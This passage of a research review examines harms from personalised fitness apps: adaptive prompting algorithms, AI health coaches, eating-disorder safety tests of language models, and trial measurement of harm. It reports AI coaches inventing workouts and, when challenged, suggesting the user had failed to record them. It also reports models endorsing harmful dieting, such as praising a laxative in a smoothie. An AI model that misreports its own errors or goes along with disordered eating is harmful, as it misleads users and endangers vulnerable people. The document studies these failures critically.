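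*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) says such an effect might fade because people get used to the suggestions or find them a burden. The difference matters for wellbeing, since Ruth can ignore a familiar message without minding it, while an unwelcome one may irritate her every time. Both could lead to the same step counts. According to a 2021 paper with the same title, the designers had tried to prevent both problems by aiming for an average of two suggestions a day in early testing.

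### Counting the future cost of a prompt

Suppose a prompt gets Ruth to walk 60 more steps now, but makes her a little more tired of the app, so that she walks 15 fewer steps on each of the next five occasions. The overall effect is:

60 − (5 × 15) = −15 steps

A bandit algorithm whose reward covers only the next half hour would record a gain of 60 and keep sending prompts. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) designed an algorithm for the app's second version to account for the later losses. They built it for a 90-day trial with people with slightly raised blood pressure.

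The algorithm keeps a running total called the dosage, which stands for how much prompting a person has had recently:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has just sent a suggestion

If Ruth starts at zero and gets one suggestion, her dosage rises to 1. If she then gets no more, it halves in about 14 occasions, or nearly three days. If she instead gets a suggestion on every occasion, it climbs towards 20.

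Each night, the algorithm estimates how many steps would follow later with and without a suggestion at a given dosage. The difference is the later loss from sending one. The next day, it calculates the probability that the immediate gain will exceed that loss, and sends the suggestion with that probability. It keeps the probability between 10% and 80% so that it continues to learn about both options. If there were no uncertainty about the figures in Ruth's example, it would send the suggestion only 10% of the time, because the gain of 60 is smaller than the later loss of 75.

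In practice, the algorithm gives less weight to steps that are further in the future. In the team's simulations, the best setting counted each occasion at 90% of the one before. The future cost in the example then becomes:

15 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) ≈ 55 steps

This is less than 60, so the algorithm would favour a prompt that leaves Ruth 15 steps worse off. (The real algorithm uses the logarithm of the step count, so these numbers are only an illustration.) Looking further ahead would correct the error but make the estimates less reliable and slow learning.

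A larger gap is that the algorithm measures the burden of its prompts only in lost steps. If the prompts annoy Ruth, it subtracts nothing until she starts walking less.

Liao and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users based on the 37 people in the earlier trial. For 29 of them, its total reward was higher than a standard bandit's. The two algorithms also differed in how they estimated what people would do without a prompt, so the dosage may not explain all of the improvement.

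A pilot with eight real people followed. Seven walked more in the half hour after each decision than they had in their first week, before they installed the app, and the average gain across all eight was 125 steps. The pilot had no control group, and other features of the app may have helped.

Two of the eight show how hard it is for the algorithm to stop sending suggestions in time. One person responded well until about 10 July, when the effect began to weaken after many suggestions. The algorithm did not really start to cut back until 16 July, about 30 decisions later. For another person, the estimated effect fell below zero, but the chance of a suggestion stayed between 20% and 40%. With five decisions a day, this person got one or two prompts a day that probably did nothing. Liao and colleagues considered this too many and began to revise the algorithm.

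Longer studies can also miss people who stop using an app. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* uses data from HeartSteps II, a year-long trial in California. The researchers needed detailed records, so they selected ten participants who were each missing less than 40% of the main data. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who stopped using the app.

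The team behind the original app plans a third version whose algorithm will measure success by how users feel about exercise instead of by step counts. Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* that these feelings seem to be a better predictor of whether people keep exercising than short bursts of activity are. The new version will also pair its walking suggestions with something pleasant. These changes should make it less likely to send Ruth a prompt that gets her walking but makes her resent it. It has not yet been tried on users.

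### Newer trials of learned prompts

Lee and colleagues' algorithm could choose the theme and time of each day's message, but it could not skip a day. If someone was tired of messages, the best it could do was find the one that put them off least. It also picked 20% to 30% of its messages at random to keep learning. The system in the earlier trial for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression had the option of sending nothing.

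The benefit of the prompts shrank here too, though more slowly than in HeartSteps. In the first month, people who got messages chosen by the algorithm took 296 more steps a day than people who got no messages. In the second month, the difference was 210. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that keeping people involved for longer "remains a challenge", in the version of their paper that the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* accepted in August 2026.

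One group received messages chosen from their answers to an initial survey, and they did no better than people who got random ones. The selection rule often sent them messages about using their surroundings, which assumed, for example, that they had pavements or stairs nearby. Users rated this theme the worst. The mismatch may not have harmed anyone, but daily suggestions that people can't follow give them a good reason to mute an app.

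In the final survey, 78% of people in the algorithm group said they would recommend the messages to friends or family, compared with 74% of those who got random ones. However, 49% of the people who had received no messages said the same, which suggests that many answers reflected general goodwill. Only 28% of the people in the main analysis completed the survey, and those who were fed up may have been the least likely to respond.

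A much larger study, *NudgeRank* (2024), sent personalised messages to 84,764 users of a health app for 12 weeks. They walked 6.17% more than users who received none. Users rated 11.7% of the messages they opened as useful and 1.9% as not useful, and presumably left the rest unrated. People who are tired of notifications probably don't open them, so these ratings are likely to be more favourable than users' overall opinion. The paper describes the messages as daily, but the total of 1.12 million is only about 13 per person, or roughly one a week. If that figure is right, the study provides little evidence about the burden of daily messages.

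Some ongoing or planned trials will allow for silence or for choice. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* describes one for cardiac rehabilitation patients, who have a 50% chance of getting an activity suggestion at each decision in the first week, before the algorithm takes over. But patients reach that stage only after they have worn a Fitbit for at least eight hours on seven days. Anyone who gives up in the first few days, when Kidman and colleagues found that dropout was highest, will never receive the algorithm's suggestions.

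*Automated Personalized Goal Setting for Individual Exercise Behavior* (Caro, Nguyen and Lipman, 2025) describes a 40-day trial with 500 students, planned for early 2026. One group would choose the difficulty of its own workouts, a second would choose with advice from a bandit algorithm, and the algorithm would choose for the third. The trial could show whether people complete fewer workouts when an app chooses the difficulty for them.

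Caro and colleagues also point out that most apps use personalisation more to increase engagement than to produce lasting changes in behaviour. An algorithm rewarded for engagement would count Ruth's departure as a failure even if she had left because walking had become a habit, and it might send her more reminders to get her to return. This harm is hypothesised, but it follows directly from the choice of reward.

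## What risks do AI health coaches add?

The systems described so far choose from messages, goals or profiles prepared in advance, so a designer can read every option before users see it. An AI coach writes new advice each time, so nobody at the company will have checked its reply when Ruth asks about a sore knee, a bad night or losing weight before a wedding. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) points out that language models can also answer the same question differently on different days.

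### Who offers AI coaches, and what data they read

Google now offers its coach in more than 30 countries to adults with a Fitbit or Pixel Watch. *Google's Fitbit Edge tracker arrives with Gemini coaching software* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the newest device to come with the coach is the Fitbit Edge, a $179.99 tracker that reached shops in late October. According to Google's *Personal health coach built with Gemini*, which describes an earlier test version, the coach reads data from the wearer's devices, profile and other apps. It also saves what users tell it as "Coach Notes" and uses them in later advice. Users can now also add medical records and meal photos.

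OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026. It could connect to Apple Health, MyFitnessPal, Weight Watchers and Peloton, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health With Apple Health Integration* (2026). In July, OpenAI opened a new version to US adults on free and paid plans. If users give permission, ChatGPT can now use their sleep, activity, medications and test results in any conversation, even one about choosing a restaurant. In a sample conversation in OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT recommends a 25-minute walk after dinner because the user has missed a workout.

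Data from WHOOP, Oura, Garmin, Strava and MyFitnessPal can reach ChatGPT through Apple Health, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. People who use those products can therefore get AI coaching even if the maker doesn't offer it. The same help page describes a setting that lets parents turn the feature off on teenagers' accounts, which suggests some teenagers can use it.

### From a sensor reading to advice

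*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes a research system that turns sensor data into advice. The user uploads their Apple Health records, and software converts them into daily figures for sleep, heart-rate variability, fitness and activity. A statistical model uses these figures to predict the user's stress, soreness and injury risk. A language model, Qwen3-235B, then uses the results in its conversation with the user.

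The predictions are weak. The researchers measured them with R², which is 0 if a prediction is no better than guessing the average every day and 1 if it is perfect. The figures were 0.50 for stress, 0.40 for injury risk and 0.28 for soreness. The typical error of such a prediction is:

typical error = √(1 − R²) × standard deviation

If soreness on a ten-point scale has a standard deviation of 2 points, guessing the average every day would typically be off by 2 points. The prediction would typically be off by about 1.7 points (√0.72 × 2), which is only slightly better.

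A language model can turn that prediction into a sentence such as "Your legs are still recovering from Tuesday's hill walk, so take it easy today". This sounds like knowledge of Ruth's body and doesn't show how uncertain the prediction was. Carnes's runners felt readier after a favourable fake report, so a convincing explanation might also change how people feel, but harm from such explanations is still a hypothesis.

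Errors can also come from missing data. Matt Evans, a reviewer at TechRadar, left his Fitbit off for a day, and the coach described it as "a full recovery day with minimal movement". TechRadar's *‘Nonstop lies from the AI’* reports that another user took their tracker off for a couple of hours and the app recorded the time as sleep.

Some of the user's history may be missing or out of date. OpenAI warns that a medication may stay listed after someone stops taking it. Scores that a company calculates with its own formula may not transfer to ChatGPT, so someone with an Oura ring could get a sleep score from Oura's app and a different assessment from ChatGPT.

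The language model can also make things up. Will Sattelberg, a journalist at 9to5Google, found that Google's coach correctly described his sleep and a recent workout but added a five-mile run he had never taken. Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would* (2026) reports that when he questioned this, the coach's reply acknowledged the mistake but also suggested that he had failed to record the run. A Fitbit Inspire owner received an analysis of their exercise form, which the device can't measure.

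Users can ask Google's coach to log a meal or correct a workout, so it can change their records as well as read them. In TechRadar's *‘This is a neverending fight’*, a user complains that it greatly overestimated the calories in eggs and underestimated them in Greek yogurt. If it overestimates Ruth's food by 200 kcal a day and she eats until the app shows her target of 1,600, she will eat only 1,400, and the coach may base its later advice on the wrong entries. ChatGPT can't write to Apple Health, but it can save memories from health conversations, so a misunderstanding could affect its later advice too.

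### What users complain about

TechRadar's *Fitbit’s Gemini AI coach is giving users ‘unhinged’ fitness advice* (2026) collects complaints that users posted on Reddit. One person told Google's coach that their walks were slow because the dog stopped to sniff. The coach later asked whether they could leave the dog behind to go faster. Another user got similar advice about a toddler and turned the coach off. A third complained that it kept telling them to rest.

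These mismatches are new because the coach gives the impression of having listened, which an unsuitable step goal does not. The dog owner had given the coach the right information, and it had replied that it understood, but it still treated the walk as a workout.

The harms users report are mostly irritation, bad advice and giving up on the coach. None of the complaints describes an injury or illness, and we can't tell from them how common the problems are. In *I wanted to hate Google Health's new AI Coach chatbot* (2026), Evans explains that he ended up liking the coach. A later update lets users hide the AI.

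### Agreeing with a harmful goal

Language models tend to agree with users, which is dangerous if someone wants help with a diet of 500 calories a day. Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of mpathic, gives this example in the Axios article. An ordinary app can refuse any target below a fixed limit, but a user can ask an AI coach for the same diet in many ways.

mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026) presents a test in which clinicians wrote conversations containing signs of risk and scored the models' replies. All six models did worse on eating disorders than on suicide. People at risk of an eating disorder often talk about dieting, discipline or fitness, and these are normal subjects for a health coach. In one conversation, a user mentioned putting a laxative in a protein smoothie, and the reply called this a "smart mom move".

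According to GeekWire, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of harmful behaviour in the eating disorder conversations. GPT-5.2 was often supportive but was also the most likely to give harmful or risky information. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled serious cases better than subtle ones. The published summaries do not include failure rates. mpathic also works for several AI companies whose models it may have tested. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

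*Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) tested what makes a model refuse, using 11,712 prompts that paired what a user might reveal with different requests. In a worrying context, the user mentioned an eating disorder or gave a misleading reason for asking, such as claiming to be a professional. A risky request might be for a one-day meal plan of no more than 1,000 calories. The table shows how often each model refused completely, according to an automatic count.

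| Context and request | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary context, ordinary request | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Ordinary context, risky request | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Worrying context, ordinary request | 46% | 94% | 46% |
| Worrying context, risky request | 70% | 83% | 97% |

The models rarely refused requests for a very restrictive diet unless the user also gave another reason for concern. This matters because many people with eating disorders don't tell anyone or don't realise they are ill.

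One of the paper's authors, a clinician, read 268 of the replies and judged 44.7% of them safe. About three-quarters of the prompts in the sample were risky by design, so this figure doesn't estimate how safe the replies would be in everyday use. But even when the context and the request were ordinary, she judged about 30% of the advice from Gemma and Llama unsafe, compared with 4% for Qwen. The automatic count may be wrong for Qwen. Qwen gave advice in all 45 of the sampled replies to prompts with a worrying context, but if the count were right, more than half of them would be expected to be refusals.

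These were small models from 2024, but newer versions of Qwen and Gemma still had the problem. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer for Whom?*, gave 97 real questions from an online eating disorder forum to Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6-27B. They asked each question once on its own and 16 more times, each with a different short description of the user. Out of almost 5,000 replies, only about two were flat refusals. The researchers don't think models should simply refuse more often, because that would also deny people useful answers to ordinary questions about food.

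Claude, another language model, rated each reply on seven kinds of risk, such as encouraging disordered behaviour or helping someone hide symptoms. A reply earned two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high:

safety score = points earned ÷ 14

When given a description of the user, GLM averaged 82.8%, Gemma 79.5% and Qwen 67.7%. These scores can make the advice look safer than it is. A reply with low risk in five categories, medium in one and high in one would score 11 out of 14, or 79%, even if the high-risk part told someone how to eat dangerously little.

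The models generally gave safer replies when they had more information about the user. High-risk replies were about twice as common when the models received only the question, and mentioning an eating disorder raised safety scores by 10 to 14 points. This favours personalisation, since a coach that has information about a user's illness may give safer advice.

When the description gave a high body mass index (weight relative to height) instead of a low one, scores were about 15 points lower for Gemma and GLM and 25 points lower for Qwen. This is worrying because the questions were the same and people of any size can have an eating disorder. An AI coach that knows a user's weight might therefore be less careful with heavier people, though this is still a hypothesis about real products. Scores were also slightly lower for men than for women, and for Black and Asian users than for white users.

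Claude saw the descriptions too, so the way it judged the replies could explain some of these gaps. A clinician checked its ratings on 30 questions and agreed with 74% of them. When they disagreed, Claude usually rated the reply as less risky, so the true scores may be lower. However, the clinician did not see the original questions, which makes it harder to judge whether advice suits the person who asked.

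Other studies found both good and bad replies. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, researchers posed as teenagers, and the chatbots' eating advice ranged from having a balanced diet to restricting food. The review *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* cites evidence that language models can respond to concerns about symptoms with empathy and clinically appropriate advice.

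All of these tests examined the underlying models, not Google's coach or ChatGPT while it was using a person's health data. They also focused on eating, so they provide little evidence about advice on sleep or training. OpenAI reports that doctors tested its health feature extensively before release and that its GPT-5.6 models outperformed GPT-5.5 on a set of difficult health tasks. But good results on medical questions don't show that a model would notice an unhealthy goal in a request for a workout plan.

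### The Tessa case

In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, after it gave users harmful advice about eating. Researchers had tested the chatbot in randomised trials, according to *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on AI in eating disorder treatment.

A trial can miss a rare problem. If one user in 1,000 received a dangerous reply, there would be a 74% chance that nobody in a 300-user trial received one. A company may also change its software after the trial, in which case the results apply to a version that people no longer use.

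People may also trust such a chatbot too much. *Private Yet Social* (2024) reports on WellnessBot, a language-model chatbot that researchers built to help people manage an eating disorder. The researchers identified potential harms because users misunderstood how the AI worked, and because neither the users nor the chatbot fully understood the users' health.

### Do AI coaches help people?

Older, scripted chatbots increased activity by an average of 735 steps a day across 19 trials, according to research cited in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026). These results may not apply to coaches built on language models, which are more flexible but can make things up.

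There is less evidence about the newer coaches. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* describes a 2025 pilot trial by Oh and colleagues of 36 patients, in which those who used a conversational AI were more active than the control group. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, found mixed evidence overall, though benefits were somewhat more consistent for short-term changes in health behaviour. In one study it covers, adults who used a simple talking chatbot for three weeks reported higher wellbeing.

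*Bloom* (2025) describes a four-week experiment that randomly assigned 54 people to an activity app with a language-model coach or to the same app without one. The researchers designed the study mainly to learn how people experienced the app, and it was too small to show reliably whether the coach affected people's activity.

*MoveMentor* (Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned randomised trial of an AI assistant that encourages adults to be more active. Like most trials of step goals and leaderboards, the trial focuses on physical activity. To detect harm, a trial of an AI coach would also need to check the coach's advice.

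## How is harm measured, and what do the measures miss?

Most trials of fitness apps count steps or minutes of exercise, so they can miss distress in people who stay active. Researchers can look for harm in several other ways, but each has gaps.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | When someone opens the app, wears the device or stops | Why they do it and how they feel |
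| Step counts | Changes in walking | Other exercise, and distress in people who keep walking |
| Mood, stress and self-esteem scales | Changes in a group's average, or a large drop in one person | Short-lived upsets, and people who don't answer |
| Comparison scales | How inclined someone is to compare themselves with others | Whether comparing hurts them |
| Daily surveys | The same person's good and bad days | Days when someone is too upset or busy to reply |
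| Interviews | How a feature came to upset someone | How common the problem is |
| Social media posts | Complaints that researchers didn't think to ask about | People who don't post, and how common the problem is |
| Adverse-event reports | Injuries, illness and other medical problems | Guilt or shame, unless someone asks about them |

### Police officers with Fitbits

Different measures can produce different results for the same people. In *The Physical Activity Wearables in the Police Force (PAW-Force) study*, Buckingham, Morrissey and colleagues (2020) gave Fitbits and a workplace health app called Bupa Boost to 180 police officers and staff in south-west England. For the first six weeks, participants used only individual features, such as goals. For the next six, they could also compare themselves with colleagues and compete against them. They could then keep using both products for another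 five months.

Step counts did not change significantly over the 12 weeks, but participants reported exercising more. Interviews suggested this was because some people had taken up boxing or water sports, for which they couldn't wear the device, and others were doing more strength training. Night shifts caused a different error, because the Fitbit starts a new day at midnight. One inspector said it could show only 3,000 steps for a day when he still had ten hours before bed.

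On the questionnaires, stress did not change significantly, and the average score for mental quality of life was 1.75 points higher after eight months. But a small number of participants reported guilt and a sense of failure when they missed goals, or anxiety and rumination (going over the same worries repeatedly) from tracking their activity and sleep. Two people withdrew from the study because of such effects. One constable said seeing how badly she had slept made her anxious about the night ahead. A few people like her would barely change the average, and anyone who withdrew before the last questionnaire would not have affected it.

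The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the devices caused the average improvement. It also can't show whether comparing themselves with colleagues harmed participants. Only 7% preferred the social phase, while 56% preferred the individual one, but the social phase always came second and relied on an app that many found hard to use.

### Why engagement is a poor stand-in for wellbeing

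Usage logs are inexpensive to collect and cover every user, so it is tempting to measure success by engagement. For example, *Personalised Step Thresholds and Physical Activity Incentives* is the registration of a trial with 20,200 members of a health insurer's programme. It lists engagement as the main aim of personalising step targets.

A usage log could make the constable who worried about her sleep data look like a keen user of the sleep feature. Another officer stopped wearing her Fitbit because it had already helped her become more active, and said she would wear it again if she became less active. The log would show that she stopped using it, just as it would for the two people who withdrew in distress. Buckingham and colleagues therefore suggest that using an app enough to get the desired result may matter more than using it for a long time.

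The measured share of people who keep using a device depends on whether non-respondents are counted. After eight months, 119 people said they still wore their Fitbits, which was 83% of those who answered the questionnaire but 66% of the 180 who started.

A trial of a mental health programme called StayWell shows that people who respond more don't necessarily improve more. According to *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, researchers randomly assigned 1,121 adults to receive text messages picked by an algorithm, messages picked without personalisation, or only questions about their mood. The group that received only the questions answered them most often, but average depression and anxiety scores fell by about a quarter across the trial, with no significant differences between the groups.

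Links between engagement and exercise can mislead too. *NudgeRank* reports that people who opened more of the app's messages were more active. The researchers chose at random who received messages, but users decided whether to open them, and active people may be more interested in messages about activity.

### What questionnaires ask about

A questionnaire can miss harm if its questions are too broad. *Use of Health and Well-Being Technology, Basic Psychological Needs* describes a survey of 8,806 adults in Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland. Researchers contacted participants each autumn from 2022 to 2024 and asked how often they used health apps, coaching apps, fitness trackers and smart rings. They also asked whether new technologies intruded on participants' lives (autonomy frustration), made them doubt their abilities (competence frustration) or brought them closer to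 others (relatedness).

The researchers had predicted that people who used more health technology would feel less frustrated. Instead, greater use was associated with slightly more of both kinds of frustration (a standardised association of 0.06 for each), and with a somewhat stronger sense of connection to others (0.14). An association of 0.06 means that a fairly large increase in use went with about a quarter of a point more frustration on the survey's scale from 3 to 21. Use in one year did not predict frustration the next.

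The survey is weak evidence that fitness apps frustrate people, because its questions were about new technologies in general. Someone annoyed by work messages could have scored high on intrusion while enjoying their step counter. The survey also combined very different products and did not ask what people used them for.

Identification with other users of new technology accounted for about 86% of the link with autonomy frustration and 49% with competence frustration. The researchers suggest that belonging to this group brings pressure to keep up. But people who became more interested in technology in general may have both bought more health devices and felt more pressure from technology as a whole.

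The survey included a short version of the Iowa–Netherlands Comparison Orientation Measure (INCOM), a standard questionnaire about how much people tend to compare themselves with others. The links with frustration stayed much the same after the researchers adjusted for INCOM scores, health, self-esteem and happiness. INCOM may help identify people who compare themselves often, but it doesn't measure whether a particular leaderboard upsets them. Questionnaires may not reveal which comparisons suit them either, since people's stated preferences were the opposite of the algorithm's choices in Zhu and colleagues' trial.

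Daily surveys can ask about a specific moment, but answering them may affect how people feel. *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health*, a review of symptom tracking, describes people becoming anxious about choosing the wrong answer, more aware of their symptoms, or guilty about missing an entry. If an app user has to rate her mood five times a day, some of her irritation may come from the survey rather than the app. Researchers can allow for this by giving the same survey to a comparison group.

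### When discouraged people leave

Only 53% of the original participants answered the third round of the six-country survey, and younger people were more likely to drop out. Dropout can make an app look better than it is, especially if the people it discourages leave the study first.

Suppose 100 people use an app and walk 6,000 steps a day on average. Thirty of them, who average 4,000 steps, become discouraged and leave. Together the 100 people walked 600,000 steps a day, of which the leavers contributed 120,000, so the average for the remaining 70 is:

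(600,000 − 120,000) ÷ 70 ≈ 6,857 steps

The average has gone up by 14%, though nobody is walking more. If the 30 leavers also cut back to 3,500 steps, the average for all 100 people would have fallen to 5,850.

The remedy for bias from dropout is intention-to-treat analysis, in which researchers analyse everyone as part of the group they were assigned to, whether or not they kept using the app. It works best if researchers keep collecting data on people who leave. Otherwise they have to make assumptions about the missing data and check how much the result depends on those assumptions.

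The measured rate of harm can depend heavily on how researchers treat missing data. The review *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* describes a trial in which nobody who completed the study became clearly more depressed, with or without the programme. When the researchers counted everyone with missing data as worse, the rate rose to 11% in the programme group and stayed at zero in the control group. The true rate in the programme group could be anywhere between zero and 11%.

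Missing data are a particular problem when one group loses more people than another. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* reports a trial with follow-up data on adverse events for 59% of the control group but only 40% of the people given a mental health app. Among those with data, depression had worsened in about 10% of the controls and 9% of the app users, but what happened to the 312 app users without data is unknown.

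Lee and colleagues analysed only people who had recorded at least 500 steps on seven or more days in the month before the study and in each month of it. This left out anyone who got fed up and stopped wearing their Fitbit early in the first month. The researchers also excluded people who turned out to have been walking 8,000 steps or more before the study, which is less of a concern because the prompts could not have affected those steps. The main analysis covered 59% of the people assigned to the algorithm and 55% of those assigned to no prompts.

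That gap is small, but it could still distort the result because the effect was small too. Suppose the extra people missing from the no-prompt group had lost 1,000 steps a day relative to the rest of the group. Leaving them out would make that group's average about 60 steps too high, and the algorithm's estimated advantage of 210 steps in the second month would be too low. If the missing people had gained steps instead, the estimate would be too high.

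### How often trials record harm

Researchers can also ask about harm directly in trials. In medical research, an adverse event is any "untoward medical occurrence", according to the international guidelines quoted in *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*. This definition fits a rash or a fall better than shame about a missed goal. For mental health treatments, the paper adds worsening symptoms, new symptoms and a failure to improve, since an ineffective treatment may keep someone from getting a better one.

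Many trials of health apps don't report adverse events. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (2024) found that only 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps (32%) reported them. *Effectiveness of mHealth Interventions Aimed at Promoting Physical Activity*, a review of programmes for workers, had information on adverse events for 8 of 17 studies. *Mobile Phone Messaging–Based Interventions to Improve Physical Activity in Patients With Cancer*, a review of text messages that encourage patients to exercise, found that 7 of 13 studies reported whether any adverse events had occurred. Trials in leading medical journals have mentioned adverse events more often. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, cites a review in which 89% of 133 reports from 2006 and 2007 did so, though nearly half gave no information about people who had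 withdrawn because of adverse events.

The harms in the two exercise reviews were mostly physical. The workers' most common problem was skin irritation from the device, and the cancer patients had falls and joint pain. If Buckingham and colleagues had recorded only medical problems, they would have listed five people with skin irritation and missed the guilt and rumination.

Some participants may have got worse even when a study reports "no adverse events". *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* found seven studies that made this statement, and all seven also described events that should have counted, such as worsening symptoms.

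Researchers may also miss harm because they wait for participants to mention it. *Invisible Harms, Visible Benefits?* reviewed 309 studies of exercise for people with neurodevelopmental disorders, most of which did not report how they looked for harm. Only 14 had planned a method in advance, while 44 relied mainly on participants to report harm unprompted. The same problem affects apps in everyday use. *Using Postmarket Surveillance to Assess Safety-Related Events in a Digital Rehabilitation App* drew on messages that users had sent to their coach or to customer support. Nobody had asked the users to report problems, which the researchers think led to an undercount.

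*USleep*, a trial of audio recordings for better sleep, measured harm more actively, in two ways. The researchers asked people whether the app had harmed them, and 12 (3.6% of those who downloaded it) said it had. Their complaints included feeling more stressed and coming to rely on the app to fall asleep. The researchers also counted people whose sleep problems had worsened by more than measurement error was likely to explain. They found ten among the 408 people who completed the follow-up, one in the control group and nine across the three app groups. These are too few to show whether the app was responsible.

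Counts of people who get worse while using an app need a comparison group, because some people get worse whatever they use. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* found that about 6.7% of people given a mental health app deteriorated, but they were no more likely to deteriorate than people in the control groups. This is reassuring about mental health apps, although only a minority of trials reported the figures, and the finding doesn't cover leaderboards or calorie targets.

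### A trial that could isolate harm from personalisation

To test whether personalisation itself causes harm, researchers could randomly assign people to three versions of one app. The first would use an algorithm to choose comparison messages for each user, the second would pick from the same messages at random, and the third would send none. Everyone would have the same step counter and answer the same questions about mood, stress and self-esteem, including after they stopped using the app.

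Suppose mood becomes clearly worse in 5% of people who get no messages, 7% of those who get random ones and 10% of those who get personalised ones. Messages would account for two percentage points of the increase and personalisation for another three. A trial would need about 1,350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 7% and 10%.

Researchers would also have to decide before the trial which kinds of user to examine separately, such as the least active or those who score high on INCOM. A feature can have opposite effects on different people, as the Fitbit leaderboards seemed to, but testing many subgroups after the trial would probably turn up some differences by chance. Studying subgroups also takes many more participants. If a subgroup made up a quarter of users, each arm of the trial would need about 5,400 people to detect the same difference within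 that subgroup.

Lee and colleagues' trial comes closest in design and size. It assigned more than 3,300 people to each of its personalised, random and no-prompt groups. But it included no wellbeing scale, and only 18% of the no-prompt group completed the final survey.

The DIAMANTE trial tested text messages in similar groups of people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. *Diabetes and Depression Text Messaging Intervention (DIAMANTE)* (Aguilera and Lyles, 2022) lists suitable planned outcomes, among them depression, weekly mood, rumination and anxiety. However, the 2024 results paper, *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, reports only steps. Daily steps rose by an estimated 606 over 24 weeks in the personalised group, compared with 59 in the random group and 136 in the control group.

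The missing mood results would be especially useful because some of the messages told people that they had not reached their goal the day before. The algorithm also learned to withhold the daily feedback message less often, 6% of the time compared with about 20% when the choice was random. Step counts alone can't show whether people with depression found the extra messages encouraging or wearing. However, the trial analysed only 168 people, so it could have detected only a large effect on mood. The planned trial in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, with about 75 patients in the personalised condition, will have the same limitation.

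StayWell reported mental health outcomes for personalised and unpersonalised messages, but its messages drew on psychological therapy and did not set exercise goals or compare people with one another. Its control group also answered questions about mood, so the trial can't show how people would have fared without any messages. An exploratory analysis suggested that the algorithm helped people with milder depression, but confirming this would require a new trial.

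## What reduces the harm?

Few trials of fitness apps measure how people feel, so most proposed remedies rest more on argument than on evidence. The table grades twelve remedies by how well they have been tested. A remedy is "tested" if researchers randomly assigned people to versions with and without it and measured the harm it is meant to reduce. It is "partly tested" if they tested something similar, or measured only activity or motivation.

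| Remedy | Grade | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller gaps to comparison targets | Partly tested | Very active users may have nobody to chase |
| Comparison targets who seem similar | Partly tested | Similarity may also increase envy |
| A choice of whom to see | Partly tested | People may pick someone who doesn't help them |
| No ranking, or a hidden one | Partly tested | Some inactive people may exercise less |
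| Regular mixed comparisons | Only proposed | Some days will suit the user less well |
| Lower limits on calorie targets | Only proposed | No single limit suits everyone |
| Rest days, streak pauses and goals that can fall | Partly tested | An easier goal may motivate less |
| User override | Partly tested | Inactive users may set unrealistic goals |
| Screening for eating-disorder risk | Only proposed | False alarms |
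| Mood or burden in the reward | Partly tested | More questions for users to answer |
| Limits on exploration | Only proposed | Slower learning |
| Human review of warning signs | Only proposed | Staff time and loss of privacy |

None of the twelve gets the top grade. The short course in Zahrt and colleagues' trial comes closer, because people who took it maintained their positive feelings while the comparison group's declined.

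### Changing the comparison

In *Smartphone apps providing social comparison for health behavior change*, Arigo and Suls argue that apps should fit comparison features to the person and the situation. They also point out that researchers use the term "social comparison" inconsistently. It can refer to a leaderboard, a group average or a single profile, so a remedy that works for one may not work for another.

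An app could limit the gap, for example by never showing Ruth anyone more than 20% ahead of her, but the evidence that this helps is weak. In Arigo's second study, students' motivation rose more after they chose someone 30% or 40% ahead than after they chose someone 10% ahead. In the two trials of team feedback, a middling target also didn't clearly work better than a high one. If the app calculates the gap from yesterday's steps, it should keep the same target for about a week. Otherwise the target will rise each time Ruth walks more.

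Making other users seem similar has mixed results. The "similar player" label helped only experienced gamers, and in Fallon and colleagues' leaderboard experiment, similarity in age and gender was linked to more envy. Similarity in step counts was not linked to more envy, so matching people by activity may be safer, though neither experiment measured walking.

Letting people choose which peers they see respects their wishes, but they don't always choose well. An option to see nobody may have little downside. In Lim's work experiment, people who preferred not to see information about their peers were no more productive when they saw it.

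The best evidence for removing rankings comes from the experiment with GameFit and ExploreFit. The app that focused on users' own goals produced about half as much stress as the one with a leaderboard, and at least as much exercise. But the apps differed in other ways, and the paper had reporting problems. Removing leaderboards could also harm inactive people who benefit from them. A leaderboard that is off by default might keep most of that benefit, since the students whose step counts rose in the Fitbit study had all chosen to join one.

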